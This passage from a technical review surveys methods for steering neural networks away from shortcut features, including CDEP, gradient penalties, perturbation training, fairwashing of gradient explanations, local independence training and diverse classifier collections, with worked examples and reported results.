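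Their alternative, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits the network's scores into the contribution of a chosen group of inputs and the contribution of everything else, then penalizes the chosen group's contribution. For the colored digits, they penalized what each pixel contributes on its own, since one pixel can reveal color but not shape. Accuracy rose to only 31.0%. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut has its own pixels, the gradient penalty reached 99.0% accuracy and CDEP reached 97.2%.

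Rieger and colleagues also tested both methods on photographs of skin lesions, using a network pretrained on ImageNet. About half the benign cases and none of the malignant ones include a colored patch. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 with ordinary training, 0.89 with CDEP and 0.75 with the gradient penalty. This comparison is probably unfair to the gradient penalty, which needs much more memory because it has to differentiate through a gradient. They had to train it with small batches and a low learning rate, and could not search widely for better settings.

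Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, identify a more general problem. The penalty makes the output flat at each training point but does not constrain it further away. They trained a small network on two inputs, with the second marked as irrelevant. The decision boundary ran vertically past every training point, as the penalty requires, but curved between them, so larger changes to the second input still changed the answer. A strong penalty on the weights straightened the boundary.

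They also prove a version of this for Gaussian process regression, which infers a smooth function from data. Even if the function's slope along the forbidden input is exactly zero at every training point, the function can still change when that input changes. Their lower bound on this change shrinks only if one assumes very smooth functions, which may be too simple to fit the useful inputs.

Their remedy is to alter the marked inputs during training while still requiring the right answer. PGD-Ex searches for the most damaging change within a set range. IBP-Ex bounds the network's output over the whole range and trains on the worst case. Such methods have trouble when there are many irrelevant inputs. In a linear example, *D* irrelevant inputs each equal the label exactly, and one relevant input equals the label plus noise of variance 1/*K*. Training with random changes to the irrelevant inputs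 gives the relevant one a weight of *K*/(*K* + *D*). With *K* = 10, that weight is 0.5 for ten irrelevant inputs and 0.01 for 990.

Heo and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. In their version of Decoy MNIST, which is harder than the original, the decoy fills half the image and switches sides at random. The table gives the lowest accuracy on any group of test images. Depending on the dataset, the groups are the digits, the two leaf classes, or the combinations of lesion type and patch.

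| Training method | Decoy MNIST (harder version) | Diseased plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Combining the methods usually helped, and on the digits it nearly doubled the accuracy of either method alone. The exception was PGD-Ex on the leaves, which did slightly better without the gradient penalty, although Heo and colleagues write that the combinations performed best on every dataset.

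Their measurements on the digits also show why the gradient penalty is not enough by itself. The network trained with the penalty had a typical gradient of 0.0023 on the decoy half, compared with 6.7 for IBP-Ex. But relative to the gradient on the digit half, it was 0.26, compared with 0.05 for IBP-Ex. The penalty had made the network less sensitive to the decoy partly by making it less sensitive to everything, as in the last row of the two-input table. A small gradient on a forbidden input is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores it, unless one compares it with the gradient on the allowed inputs.

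### When gradients mislead

Two models can agree on all realistic data and still have very different gradients. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) illustrates this with a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as ±1. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 × income. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score doesn't change it for any real applicant, because the added term is always zero. But the gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), so gender now looks negligible.

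The general cause is that real data occupy only a small part of input space, called the data manifold. Training determines how the output changes along the manifold, but not how it changes in directions that leave it. Anders and colleagues prove that when the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space, any classifier has a counterpart with the same outputs on the manifold and a gradient close to any chosen target. They also trained image networks whose gradient maps showed the number 42, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

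A fixed mask on gender would still catch the altered bank model, because the gender entry remains 0.9. "Find another explanation" would mark only taxes, the one entry above 67% of the largest, so the next model could still use gender. An orthogonality penalty would treat the original and altered models as almost entirely different (squared cosine similarity of about 0.002), even though they give every real applicant the same score.

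A fixed mask can also fail if an unmarked input carries the same information. If taxes are always 40% of income, a bank that must not use income can replace 0.1 × income with 0.25 × taxes, which leaves the scores unchanged and reduces the penalty to zero. Rieger and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained to predict reoffending. Leaving race out of the inputs, which makes its gradient exactly zero, narrowed the gap in wrongful-conviction rates only slightly. The rates were 0.47 for Black and 0.22 for white defendants with race included, and 0.44 and 0.23 without it. Rieger and colleagues attribute this to differences between the groups in other inputs, such as age.

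Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether models trained with human masks generalize better when their gradients move further onto the marked regions. The methods improved accuracy on shifted test data, but the improvement was not strongly related to how far the models' attention maps had shifted towards the regions an expert considered important. So masks can help, perhaps for reasons other than the one their designers had in mind.

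### Penalizing directions in a learned representation

*Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) points out that all these penalties need a shortcut that someone can locate among the model's inputs. When no single input corresponds to the shortcut, one can apply the penalty to an internal representation. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), this makes the later layers insensitive to the shortcut but leaves it in the representation. Projecting the shortcut out of the representation removes it at that layer, though the network may restore it elsewhere.

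In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) apply a penalty of this kind without human annotations. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them, encouraging each number to control a separate property. They then compute the absolute correlation *v*ⱼ between each number and the label, and hypothesize that shortcuts have the highest correlations. When training the classifier, they add random noise to each number in proportion to *v*ⱼ, and require the classifier to give the right answer and keep its output close to what it would be without noise.

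They show that, for small noise of strength α, this is equivalent to penalizing the classifier's squared gradient with respect to each number, weighted by α²*v*ⱼ², plus a curvature term. This is called targeted Jacobian regularization, because the Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives. Pal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.72 for color in one dataset of colored digits. A number with that correlation gets about 50 times the weight of one with correlation 0.1.

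In that dataset, the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. When color matched the label in every training image, ordinary training gave 0% accuracy on test images with the colors reversed, and targeted noise gave 70.3%. Equal noise on all the numbers did not help, and neither did targeted noise when the autoencoder failed to separate color from shape. When color carried no information, the method lowered accuracy on the same test by about four points.

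Results on photographs were mixed. In one experiment, the training set showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 31.0%, compared with 23.9% for ordinary training, and both are below the 50% expected from guessing. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating a whole background from the bird at the level of pixels. With features from a pretrained network, accuracy on the worst-performing combination rose to 87.3%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training, but that training set also contained some birds on the "wrong" background.

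The method replaces the person's knowledge with an assumption about correlations. In the colored digits, color predicts the label better than shape only when it matches the label in more than 75% of training images. If a bird's shape were the property most correlated with the label, the method would apply the strongest noise to shape.

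## The local independence penalty on input gradients

The squared-cosine penalty in the two-input table comes from local independence training (LIT), which needs no human annotations. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez introduced LIT in a 2018 interpretability workshop paper, *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*. They wanted to separate the rules that fit the data so that an expert could choose among them. In the 2019 paper that also tested NCL, Ross and colleagues used LIT to improve an ensemble's average prediction on new data.

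### From an unchanged output to a right angle

Two members *f* and *g* are locally independent at a training input *x* if the small change to *x* that most increases *g* leaves *f* unchanged. More precisely, *f* has the same value at *x* as at the input where *g* is highest among all inputs within a small distance *r* of *x*.

When *r* is small, *g* is almost linear around *x*, so the quickest way to increase it is to step along its gradient. The highest point is then about *x* + *r*∇*g*/|∇*g*|, where ∇*g* is the input gradient of *g* and |∇*g*| is its length. To first order, *f* changes by its own gradient times this step:

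change in *f* ≈ *r* (∇*f* · ∇*g*) / |∇*g*|

The dot product ∇*f* · ∇*g* multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. For nonzero gradients, it is zero only when they are orthogonal. It is symmetric, so if a small step along ∇*g* leaves *f* unchanged to first order, a small step along ∇*f* does the same for *g*.

Suppose *f* has gradient (1, 0) and *g* has gradient (1, 1). A step of length 0.1 along the gradient of *g* adds 0.071 to each input, which raises *f* by 0.071. If the gradient of *g* were (0, 1), the same step would change only the second input, and *f* would not change.

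Penalizing the change in *f* directly would share a weakness with the mask penalty, because *f* could reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything. Dividing by *r* and by the length of ∇*f* prevents this and leaves the cosine of the angle between the gradients. LIT squares the cosine because the plain cosine is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions, and members with opposite gradients still respond to the same inputs.

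For *M* members, training minimizes the average over the training examples of

Σ cross-entropy of member *m* + λ Σ cos²(∇*f*ᵢ, ∇*f*ⱼ)

where the left sum runs over the members, the right sum runs over all pairs with *i* < *j*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike NCL, this penalty doesn't conflict directly with the labels, which leave the gradients largely free.

### What the penalty means for noisy inputs

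The 2018 paper arrives at the same loss through probability. Add a tiny random perturbation δ to the input, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread σ in every direction. The outputs of the two members then change by about δ · ∇*f* and δ · ∇*g*. These changes have standard deviations σ|∇*f*| and σ|∇*g*| and covariance σ² ∇*f* · ∇*g*, so their correlation is

σ² ∇*f* · ∇*g* / (σ|∇*f*| × σ|∇*g*|) = cos(∇*f*, ∇*g*)

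Both changes are sums of the same Gaussian variables, and for such pairs zero correlation implies statistical independence, which gives the method its name. If the gradients are orthogonal, knowing how the noise changed one member's output gives no information about how it changed the other's.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For two Gaussian variables with this correlation, it is

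−½ ln(1 − cos²)

For the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1), the dot product is 1 and the lengths are 1 and √2, so the cosine is 0.71 and its square is 0.5. The mutual information is −½ ln(1 − 0.5), or about 0.35 nats (half a bit). It rises to 2.3 nats at cos² = 0.99 and grows without limit as the gradients become parallel.

When the gradients are nearly orthogonal, their squared cosine is about twice the mutual information, so penalizing either has a similar effect. The penalties differ when the members are nearly identical. If θ is the angle between the gradients, the slope of cos²θ is −sin 2θ, which is zero when the gradients coincide and only 17% of its maximum size at 5 degrees. LIT therefore pushes hardest on members whose gradients are 45 degrees apart and only weakly on members that already use the same feature. A penalty on the mutual information would push hardest on nearly identical members,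 but its slope grows without limit as the gradients align, which would make training unstable. The weak push is less of a problem if the members start from different random weights and the penalty applies from the first step.

Local independence does not constrain how members respond to large changes in the input. Two members can have orthogonal gradients everywhere and still give statistically related outputs over the whole input space, depending on the shape of that space. The 2018 paper focuses on the form of each rule rather than the values the rule takes over some region, so it uses the local condition.

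### The training step

For a task with two classes, one step of LIT looks like this:

```
take a batch of B examples (x, y)

for each member m = 1 to M:
    z[m]    = log-odds that member m gives to each x
    loss[m] = average cross-entropy of z[m] against y
    g[m]    = gradient of z[m] with respect to x

penalty = 0
for each pair i < j, and each example n in the batch:
    dot     = g[i][n] · g[j][n]
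    penalty = penalty + dot² / (|g[i][n]|² × |g[j][n]|² + 0.000001)

total = sum of all loss[m] + λ × penalty / B

compute the gradient of total with respect to all members' weights
update all members' weights
```

Training with this penalty requires second derivatives, because the penalty contains derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and these must be differentiated again with respect to the weights. For example, a bird detector *w*₁*b* + *w*₂*s*², with blueness *b* and birdlike shape *s*, has the input gradient (*w*₁, 2*w*₂*s*). The effect of *w*₂ on this gradient is given by the derivative of 2*w*₂*s* with respect to *w*₂, which is 2*s*. For networks, automatic differentiation software computes these second derivatives by backpropagating through the backpropagation that produced the input gradient.

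The number of pairs is *M*(*M* − 1)/2, which is 1 for two members, 78 for 13 and 2,016 for 64. Each pair needs only one dot product per example. For 64 networks with one hidden layer of 256 units, a forward pass takes about 16,400 multiplications per input variable, compared with 2,016 for the dot products of all the pairs. Most of the extra computation comes from the second backpropagation, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of members.

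Ross and colleagues report that LIT took about 1.5 times the usual training time. The factor is probably larger for deep networks. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*, describe a related method, FoRDE, that also pushes members' input gradients apart. An epoch with ten ResNet-18 networks took about 101 seconds with FoRDE, against 31 for a random-restart ensemble. Joint training also requires all members to be available at once, whereas one can train restarts one by one or on separate machines.

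### Choices that affect the result

**Log-odds.** Like the annotation penalty, LIT uses the gradient of the log-odds instead of the gradient of the probability, which is tiny when a classifier is confident. With two classes, the probability and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, so the exact cosine is the same for both. The penalty differs because the pseudocode adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. For two identical detectors whose "bird" probability rises by only 0.004 per unit of blueness, the formula gives about 0.0003 with probabilities and 1 with log-odds. The constant can still make the penalty too small with log-odds, since two identical members whose gradients have length 0.01 get a penalty of about 0.01 instead of 1.

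The activation function affects which parameters the penalty can adjust. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. With one hidden layer, the input gradient is a sum over the active units. Moving a unit's threshold slightly doesn't change that sum unless the unit switches on or off, so the penalty provides no gradient for adjusting the thresholds. Softplus units bend smoothly, so the penalty can adjust their thresholds too. Ross and colleagues used softplus for their two-dimensional datasets and ReLU for a larger one, and LIT recovered the intended rules with both.

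The penalty depends on the units in which the inputs are measured. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. If someone records the first input in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger and its gradient entries ten times smaller. The gradients are now (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and their squared cosine is 0.96, although the models haven't changed. This happens because the Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, which treats one unit of each input as equally important. The datasets that accompany the code from Ross and colleagues are standardized, so one unit is one standard deviation of each input. Members that use entirely separate inputs, with gradients such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), remain orthogonal whatever the units.

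**Strength of the penalty.** The 2018 paper advises choosing λ so that the penalty starts out about as large as the sum of the cross-entropies, and uses λ = 0.1 throughout. An untrained two-class network has a cross-entropy of about 0.69, so with two members the cross-entropies add up to about 1.4 and the penalty can't exceed 0.1. With 64 members, they add up to about 44 and the penalty can reach 201.6. The same λ therefore constrains a large ensemble much more strongly. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) reuses the LIT penalty but avoids this problem by dividing it by *M*².

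The released code sums the penalty over the batch but averages the cross-entropy, so its default λ of 0.01 corresponds to 2.56 in the formula above for a full batch of 256 examples.

### How many members can be independent

In *D* dimensions, at most *D* nonzero vectors can all be at right angles to one another. So with *D* input variables, LIT can make at most *D* members fully independent at any one point.

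When an ensemble has more members than inputs (*M* > *D*), the penalty can still spread the gradients apart, though they can't all be orthogonal. The smallest possible sum of squared cosines over all pairs is then *M*(*M* − *D*)/(2*D*). Three members on two inputs can have gradients 60 degrees apart, so each of the three pairs contributes 0.25 and the sum is 0.75. With thirteen members on eight inputs, the average squared cosine per pair can be as low as 0.05.

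Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad write that the number of models that satisfy the constraint grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. This holds for nearly orthogonal gradients but can't hold for exactly orthogonal ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions have a squared cosine close to zero.

In practice, the labels usually limit the number of members more than the geometry does. If only two rules in the data predict the label, a third member has no other accurate rule to learn. Ross and colleagues found that, for a reasonable range of λ, training too many members gave some of them low training accuracy rather than similar gradients. One can therefore add members until accuracy drops, much as in "find another explanation". Ross and colleagues call a set of accurate, locally independent models complete if no further accurate model is locally independent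 of all of them, and the largest such set maximal.

### Recovering rules that the experimenters had planted

The 2018 experiments test whether LIT can find a maximal set when the right answer is known. Ross and colleagues built each two-dimensional dataset by choosing two functions and keeping only the points where both had the same sign, which served as the label. Either function therefore classifies the training data perfectly. One pair was *x* and *y*, another was the same pair rotated by 60 degrees, and the third was 2*xy* and *x*² − *y*². The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and tested them on the whole square, including the regions where the two functions disagree.

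Ordinary networks learned a blend of the two functions. Pairs trained with LIT recovered the original functions fairly well, including the curved ones.

For the pair *x* and *y*, one can see why with linear classifiers. The label is positive where both inputs are positive and negative where both are negative. If the data fill those two regions, a member with the score *ax* + *by* classifies every point correctly only if neither *a* nor *b* is negative. Let a second accurate member have the score *cx* + *dy*. The penalty is zero only if *ac* + *bd* = 0, and since none of the four numbers can be negative, both products must be zero, so one member must use only *x* and the other only *y*. The pair with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) also has a penalty of zero, but the accuracy term rules it out because the second member misclassifies every positive point where *y* is larger than *x*.

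"Find another explanation" fails on this dataset because its first model already responds to both inputs everywhere, so the procedure marks both and leaves nothing for a second model. The two features here are equally simple and ordinary training uses both, whereas the networks of Shah and colleagues ignored one of two predictive features. LIT can help here by separating the features across ensemble members.

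A larger dataset had eight inputs and four rules, each depending on its own two inputs. Ross and colleagues built a separate test set for each rule, in which only that rule gave the labels. Logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a support vector machine all reached at least 99% accuracy on the training data, but scored between 47% and 77% on the four test sets, where guessing would score about 50%. An ordinary neural network also learned a mixture of the rules. Four networks trained with LIT each matched one of the rules closely.

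The last experiment used dSprites, a dataset of 64 × 64 images of simple shapes that vary in size, position and rotation. The researchers labelled only images in which size, horizontal position and vertical position were all above their medians or all below them. Because real images leave many directions of pixel space unused, they trained an autoencoder on all the images, without labels, and applied LIT to its compressed representation instead of to pixels. One of the three members then relied almost entirely on horizontal position and another on vertical position. The third was meant to rely on size but did so less cleanly, because the autoencoder had mixed size with position. This member also made some mistakes on the training data.

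These results are good evidence that the mechanism works, although the conditions favoured it. The researchers knew how many rules there were, and every rule predicted the label perfectly. They say future work should cover cases where the number is unknown or some rules are only partly reliable, but report that the method was fairly robust to noise in separate experiments.

### Gaps, random splits and extrapolation

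In their 2019 paper, Ross and colleagues examined whether independent members also make a better ensemble, starting with the two-dimensional datasets on which NCL had failed. On these datasets, random restarts produced two networks with the same boundary. LIT produced two networks that were both accurate on the training points, but their boundaries crossed the gaps between the groups of points in different directions.

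They then used five standard tabular datasets on mushrooms, radar returns from the ionosphere, sonar echoes, heart scans (SPECTF) and electricity prices. Each member was a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, and the ensemble averaged the members' probabilities. The released code trains ensembles of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 members, repeats each experiment ten times, and tries 16 values of λ between 0.0001 and 10 for LIT and for NCL, keeping the value with the best validation AUC.

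The experiments used random splits, where the test data resemble the training data, and the extrapolation splits from the NCL comparison, which hold out the outer half of each dataset. On random splits, LIT gave modest improvements at best, similar to those of other ensemble methods. It did much better on the extrapolation splits of some datasets. On ionosphere, its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.87 for random restarts. That gain is three times NCL's largest gain over restarts on any extrapolation split.

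This fits the idea that members with different gradients make different predictions away from the training data, where averaging can cancel some of their errors. But LIT showed no clear improvement on sonar or SPECTF. Those datasets contain only 208 and 267 examples, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

For the ionosphere extrapolation split, the code takes the validation examples from the outer half of the data, although a comment describes them as part of the training data. Ross and colleagues therefore chose λ using a few dozen labelled examples from the same region as the test set. NCL had the same advantage, so its comparison with LIT is fair, but random restarts have no λ to choose. LIT's gain might be smaller without a small OOD validation set.

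The other detail is that the inner half is always the same set of examples. The ten repetitions differ in their random starts and in how the outer half is divided into validation and test data, so the spread between runs understates how much the result might change with a different sample. I doubt either detail explains a difference as large as 0.09.

### Predicting deaths in intensive care

The largest dataset contained records of intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict which of them would die. With all the training data, LIT did no better than random restarts. With only 1,000 training cases, its AUC was 0.711, compared with 0.684 for restarts.

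One reason for the difference is that with more data, fewer rules fit about equally well. Suppose two laboratory values carry the same information for 98% of patients. Among 1,000 cases, the values disagree for about 20 patients, which is too few to show reliably which value to trust or how to combine them. A member that relies on either value alone therefore loses almost no accuracy. Among 100,000 cases, the values disagree for about 2,000 patients. The best model then uses both values in a particular way, and a member that LIT pushes towards one of them becomes less accurate.

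A larger training set also covers more of the situations in the test data, so members have to extrapolate less often. When the penalty didn't help, Ross and colleagues' selection procedure could choose λ = 0.0001, the smallest value they tried, which is very close to unpenalized training. That may be why LIT matched restarts on the full data instead of falling behind.

The advantage with 1,000 cases may also be somewhat overstated. The code sets aside 16% of the full dataset for validation before it cuts the training set down, so the validation set used to choose λ did not shrink with the training set. A hospital with only 1,000 records would have to take its validation cases from them.

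Ross and colleagues also showed clinicians how the networks responded to each measurement. Ordinary networks predicted a higher risk of death for older patients and for those with high blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney failure. But they tended to predict a lower risk when creatinine was high, which confused the clinicians because high creatinine is also a sign of kidney failure. One network in a pair trained with LIT associated high creatinine with a higher risk, as the clinicians expected.

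A linear example shows how both networks can be accurate. Suppose standardized urea *u* and creatinine *c* are nearly equal in most patients. A network that computes 1.5*u* − 0.5*c* then ranks patients almost the same way as either value alone would, even though its weight on creatinine is negative. The score 0.5*u* + 1.5*c* is orthogonal to it, since 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0, and ranks patients almost identically with a positive weight on creatinine. The ordinary networks' negative response to creatinine may therefore mean only that creatinine and the other signs of kidney trouble are largely redundant in these records, as Ross and colleagues interpret it, and a clinician who saw only one network couldn't tell this from high creatinine being protective.

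### A test on images

All the predictive gains in the 2019 paper come from networks with one hidden layer on tabular data. In an independent test on larger networks, Trinh and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with LIT and compared them with random restarts. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 96.4% with LIT and 96.3% without it. On artificially corrupted images, accuracy was 78.2% with LIT and 78.1% without it.

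LIT therefore helped very little, though it did no harm. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so it is closer in size to the full intensive-care dataset than to the 1,000-case one. As in the experiments of Abe and colleagues, the corruptions don't test whether models rely on a particular shortcut.

The results for FoRDE suggest that it matters how a penalty weights different input directions. Trinh and colleagues found that a version that pushes gradients apart equally in all directions reached 78.0% on the corrupted images. A version that pushes hardest in the directions in which the training images vary most reached 80.5%, with a slightly lower score on the ordinary test set (96.1%). They attribute the improvement partly to members relying less on directions in which the images hardly vary. LIT's penalty weights all pixel-level directions equally, including those in which photographs never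 vary.

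## Training a large collection and choosing one model

The CIFAR-10 test of LIT evaluated the average prediction of ten networks, so one member that relied on an unusual feature would barely have affected the result. Teney and colleagues sought such a member in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (CVPR 2022). They trained up to 96 classifiers with a penalty on their gradients, then kept one.

Each of their models has two parts. A feature extractor *f*, which all the models share, turns an image into a list of numbers *h*. A small classifier *g*ᵢ, which belongs to one model only, turns *h* into a score for each class. Training minimizes

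Σ classification loss of model *i* + λ Σ ∇*g*ᵢ(*h*) · ∇*g*ⱼ(*h*)

where the right sum runs over all pairs of models and all training examples, and ∇*g*ᵢ(*h*) is the gradient, with respect to *h*, of the score that classifier *i* gives to its top class. The classifiers start from different random weights and train at the same time, because an earlier version that trained them in sequence did not work as well.

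### Three differences from LIT

This penalty uses the plain dot product instead of LIT's squared cosine. Like the annotation mask, it therefore falls when models become less sensitive to every feature. It can also be negative, which rewards classifiers for responding to the same feature in opposite ways. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −2) have a dot product of −1.

Teney and colleagues tried many alternatives to the dot product, and none did better. Cosine distances brought no improvement, and none of their attempts to normalize the gradients worked. Taking the absolute value of every gradient entry before the dot product did about as well as keeping the signs. With absolute values, the penalty can't go below zero, and it reaches zero only if the two classifiers respond to entirely separate features. The reward for opposite responses is therefore probably not what makes the method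 work.

LIT also differs in comparing gradients with respect to the model's input, whereas here they are taken with respect to the extracted features. For photographs, the extractor is a ResNet that averages each channel over the whole image. *h* therefore measures how strongly each pattern appears but not where, so the penalty pushes classifiers to use different patterns rather than different places.

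For these features, Teney and colleagues multiply each gradient entry by the feature's own value before taking the dot product:

Σ (*h*₍c₎ × ∂*g*ᵢ/∂*h*₍c₎) × (*h*₍c₎ × ∂*g*ⱼ/∂*h*₍c₎), summed over the channels *c*

Suppose an image has the features (3, 0), and two classifiers have the gradients (1, 5) and (1, −5). The dot product of the gradients is −24, which makes the classifiers look very different. But they differ only in their response to the pattern that the second channel detects, which is absent from this image. Multiplying each gradient entry by its feature value gives (3, 0) for both classifiers, and the dot product of these vectors is 9. This variant worked clearly better than plain gradients on ResNet features. It also avoids LIT's dependence on units, because multiplying a feature's values by ten divides its gradient entry by ten and leaves the product unchanged.

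Finally, LIT averages its members' predictions after training, but Teney and colleagues expect many of their models to be bad. If one model in 64 uses the bird's shape and the rest use the sky or other parts of the background, the good model has little effect on the average.

### Why 64 classifiers fit on a laptop

The 64 classifiers share one extractor, which does most of the computation in an image network and runs once per photograph however many classifiers use its output. Training 64 complete networks with a gradient penalty would take far more computation. In one of the experiments, the extractor is a ResNet-18, which takes about 1.8 billion multiplications per photograph. Each classifier has two hidden layers of 512 units and takes about 0.5 million, so 64 of them add about 34 million, or about 2% of the extractor's total. The extractor stays frozen while the classifiers train, so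 the second derivatives that the penalty requires involve only the classifiers. Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments on one laptop.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) object in *Agree to Disagree* that if simplicity bias has already made the extractor discard a feature, no classifier on top can recover it. A network pretrained on ImageNet probably retains many features that a particular task doesn't need, but one fine-tuned on the biased data may have lost some.

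### Collages with four predictive parts

Teney and colleagues extended Shah and colleagues' digit-and-photograph images from two predictive features to four. Each collage combines a handwritten digit (0 or 1), a photographed house number (0 or 1) from the SVHN dataset, an item of clothing (pullover or coat) from Fashion-MNIST, and a vehicle (car or truck) from CIFAR-10. In the 51,200 training collages, every part predicts the label. In each of the four test sets of 10,240 collages, only one part predicts the label and the other three are random. For example, a model can exceed 50% accuracy on the vehicle test set only by using the vehicle.

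The collages are grayscale, with 8 × 8 pixels for each part. Every model is a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. The models work directly on the pixels, without an extractor, so the penalty acts on input gradients, as in LIT.

The table gives the accuracy of the best model in the collection on each test, averaged over five runs. Teney and colleagues measured the ceiling by training the same small network on collages in which only one part predicted the label.

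| Collection | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| 8 penalized models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| 16 penalized models | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 72.9 |
| 32 penalized models | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| 64 penalized models | 95.5 | 80.9 | 70.7 | 60.8 | 77.0 |
| 96 penalized models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
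| Ceiling | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

All 32 ordinary models used only the digit. Dropout, which randomly hides pixels during training, raised the average only to 65.3% at its best setting. Penalties on the size of the gradients or output scores left the average at about 62%.

Choosing the best of many models inflates its score, but by far too little to explain these gains. If 32 models guessed at random on 10,240 collages, the best would score about 51%. The best penalized models score about 10 points higher than that on vehicles and more than 30 points higher on house numbers.

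The 78.5% average combines the scores of the best model on each test, so no single model reaches it. In a collection of 32 models, the best one on digits scored 95.4% on that test and about 50% on house numbers and vehicles. The best model on vehicles was less specialized, with 56.1% on clothing.

Vehicles remained the hardest part. The best model beat guessing by 11.7 points out of a possible 18.7, compared with 45.8 out of 49.7 for digits. Even in large collections, more models relied on the digit or the clothing than on the vehicle or the house number, which may be why adding models kept helping. Teney and colleagues attribute the dip from 8 to 16 models to noise, and the house-number score did vary by about 10 points between runs at 16 models.

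Other researchers found that the method depends heavily on these conditions. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) reimplemented it in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. With 16 models, it reached 86.3% on house numbers and 60.8% on vehicles, close to the original results. When they doubled the height and width of the collages, it scored 99.8% on digits and between 49% and 52% on everything else. They suspect that penalties on input gradients weaken as the number of input dimensions grows.

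The penalty also failed when the models shared all their layers except the last and the shared layers were trained from scratch. Sixteen such models again used only the digit. So a shared extractor probably helps only if it already extracts the features that the different classifiers are each supposed to use.

With two models instead of dozens, the method helped little or not at all. Pagliardini and colleagues tried it on images that stack two handwritten digits, one easier to classify than the other. Either the models lost accuracy on ordinary test images, or they hardly improved at using the harder digit. Lee and colleagues trained two models on photographs showing waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 33.4% with the penalty and 34.8% for a random-restart ensemble. Both groups were promoting rival methods,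 and Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that more classifiers might have done better. *Predicting is not Understanding*, a 2022 follow-up by Teney and colleagues, reduces the number of models needed, partly by comparing gradients only along the data manifold.

### Activities, paintings and sketches

The Biased Activity Recognition dataset (BAR) contains photographs of six activities, each shown in one kind of place in the training set and another in the test set. For example, climbers are on rock in the training photographs and on ice in the test photographs. Teney and colleagues trained collections of 64 classifiers on features from a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50.

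| Training method | Average model | Ensemble of all 64 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 63.7 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Penalty on output scores | 64.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Diversity penalty | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |

With the diversity penalty, the best model improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. But a penalty on the squared size of each classifier's output scores, which doesn't compare models with one another, reached 67.0%, as did a penalty on the size of the gradients. The differences between these penalties are smaller than the variation between runs, so there is no evidence that diversity improved the best model more than a simpler penalty could. The ensemble trained for diversity did score about one point higher than the best alternative.

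The diversity penalty didn't widen the gap between the best model and the average one, which was 2.9 points for random restarts and 2.7 with the penalty, so it improved nearly the whole collection instead of producing a few unusual models. Teney and colleagues attribute the higher average to the greater complexity of the penalized models, which helps on BAR but, they say, won't help on every dataset. Another possible reason is that penalizing the dot product also shrinks the gradients, which helps on BAR by itself.

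PACS tests whether a model can recognize seven kinds of object in an unfamiliar visual style. Researchers train on three of its four styles (paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches) and test on the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of test style, the best of 64 models scored 82.9% with random restarts and 84.2% with the diversity penalty. Accuracy improved most on cartoons, from 78.7% to 81.1%, and stayed at 96.2% on photographs. The average model improved from 82.0% to 82.9%, so much of the gain here, too, comes from improvement across the whole collection, although the gap between best and average widened slightly, from 0.9 to 1.3 points.

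Earlier methods for PACS reported between 80.5% and 82.4% with the same type of extractor. Much of the lead over them comes from the extractor, which Teney and colleagues tuned carefully, since an ordinary classifier on top of it already averages 82.0%.

### The case for and against oracle scores

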